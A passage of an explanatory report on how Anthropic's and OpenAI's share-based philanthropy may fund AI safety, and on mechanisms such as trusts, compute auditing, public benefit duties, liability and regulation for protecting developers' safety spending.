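TechCrunch estimated the Fund, the employees' pledges and the matching shares at about $156 billion when the shares traded near $95. Four days later, Canelakes recalculated the total at $144 billion, which was $12 billion less even though no one had broken a pledge. A rise in Anthropic's value could increase the number of shares in the Fund as well as their price, because the board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises 50% above a set baseline.

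Little of this money has reached charities yet. Most shareholders can't sell for up to 180 days after the listing, and the founders may have to wait up to a year. Many employees will put their shares into donor-advised funds, accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for giving the money to charities. If Anthropic's share price falls before spring 2027, most employees will not yet have been able to turn their gifts into cash.

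Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety, because donors are also interested in causes such as global health and animal welfare. If 5% of the $144 billion went to AI safety, that would be $7.2 billion. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, has directed a little over $8 billion to all its causes since 2014, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), an Associated Press report published by AsiaOne. Coefficient Giving's founders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, invested early in Anthropic and moved their stake into a nonprofit last year, so this older source of funding also depends partly on Anthropic's success.

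Matching also has a cost for Anthropic's other shareholders, which Weinberg examines in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* (The Information). Anthropic matches with new shares, so a cash shortage wouldn't force it to stop. But if its share price fell, it would have to issue more shares to give the same amount, and its investors might object.

The OpenAI Foundation depends on OpenAI's value even more directly. It has promised $25 billion for health research and for protecting society against AI risks. At OpenAI's target valuation, the Foundation's original 26% stake would be worth $325 billion, though new investors have since reduced that percentage. Its shares are hard to sell while OpenAI is private, so each delay to the listing could delay grants. Olson expects the two listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations (*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*,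 2026).

AI safety researchers have lost a major funder this way before. The FTX Future Fund, a charity backed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had committed about $160 million by September 2022, some of it to AI safety. When FTX collapsed that November, the Fund's staff resigned and warned that the Fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants.

Money from developers' shares can also compromise researchers' independence. A safety group funded with Anthropic shares loses money if it publishes a finding that makes the price fall. Selling the shares early would solve this and protect the group from a crash. But the Public Benefit Fund alone holds nearly as many shares as Anthropic sold in its main offering, so it couldn't sell them all quickly without pushing the price down.

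### Ways to protect safety spending

A developer could ring-fence its safety budget by setting aside money or compute and giving up the right to use it for anything else. OpenAI's 2023 pledge was weak because it based the amount on compute the company had already secured, set no clear way to count it and gave no outsider the power to enforce it. Lantern could do better by paying $20 million into an independent trust whenever it raised a large round. The trust would spend $5 million a year on safety research, so each payment would cover four years of research even if Lantern later ran short of money.

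Gan's model suggests that not knowing years ahead which safety research will be worth paying for is a smaller problem than managers might think. Among the simple rules Gan tested, committing compute before knowing how well safety research would work made results only slightly worse, except when the research also made models more capable.

That exception is a serious problem, because much safety work makes models more useful. Training a model to reliably follow instructions reduces accidents and also makes the model easier to sell. A developer short of money could relabel product work as safety research and meet its target without doing anything extra.

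In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that developers log what they use their chips for and publish the totals. In their example, a developer cuts capability research from 66% of its compute to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. Dean and Larsen think basic logging would be too easy to cheat, but stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That is accurate enough to check such a large cut, but not a safety budget as small as Anthropic's, which was 6% of research compute and an even smaller share of the total.

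Evaluators with access to the companies could examine their safety work directly. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators use its systems and data to check its safety practices and track measures such as how it divides its compute. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the summer's slowdowns were a good start but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not one-off decisions. Evaluators can expose a cut to safety work, but they can reverse it only if a law or contract gives them that power.

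Anthropic already has a legal duty to consider safety, because its stated purpose as a public benefit corporation is to develop AI responsibly. Anthropic explains in its prospectus that it must also consider the people its conduct affects. But directors only have to balance these interests against shareholders', with no minimum for safety work, and they could argue that saving the company also serves its purpose. Under Delaware law, the people a dangerous model would harm can't sue to enforce the duty, because only shareholders with a large enough stake can.

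Liability for damage has a different weakness, because it works least well on the developers that are closest to failure. Suppose Lantern has only $10 million left, and its new model has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, so a $2 million test that removes the risk is well worth it for society. But Lantern can't lose more than its last $10 million, so its own expected loss is only $100,000, and it has no financial reason to pay for the test. Compulsory insurance would help, because the insurer would have its own money at risk. However, insurers have little data for pricing a disaster that has never happened, and no insurer could pay for the worst cases.

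Amodei wants a law that adds to liability instead of replacing it. According to Deutscher, it would require developers to assess risks whenever they start work on a new model or use one internally, and would have the government block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman also call for limits and write that developers should have to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold.

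Barring a developer from earning money from a more powerful model until it had done the required safety work would protect safety spending better than a fixed budget. A developer running out of cash would then have a reason to finish that work sooner, but also to do the least that regulators would accept, and regulators would need enough expertise to notice if the work was inadequate. Smaller developers might not be able to afford the tests, which would leave the market to the richest companies. And if a large developer needed a new model's revenue to pay its lenders, a government worried about the wider economy might find it hard to refuse approval.
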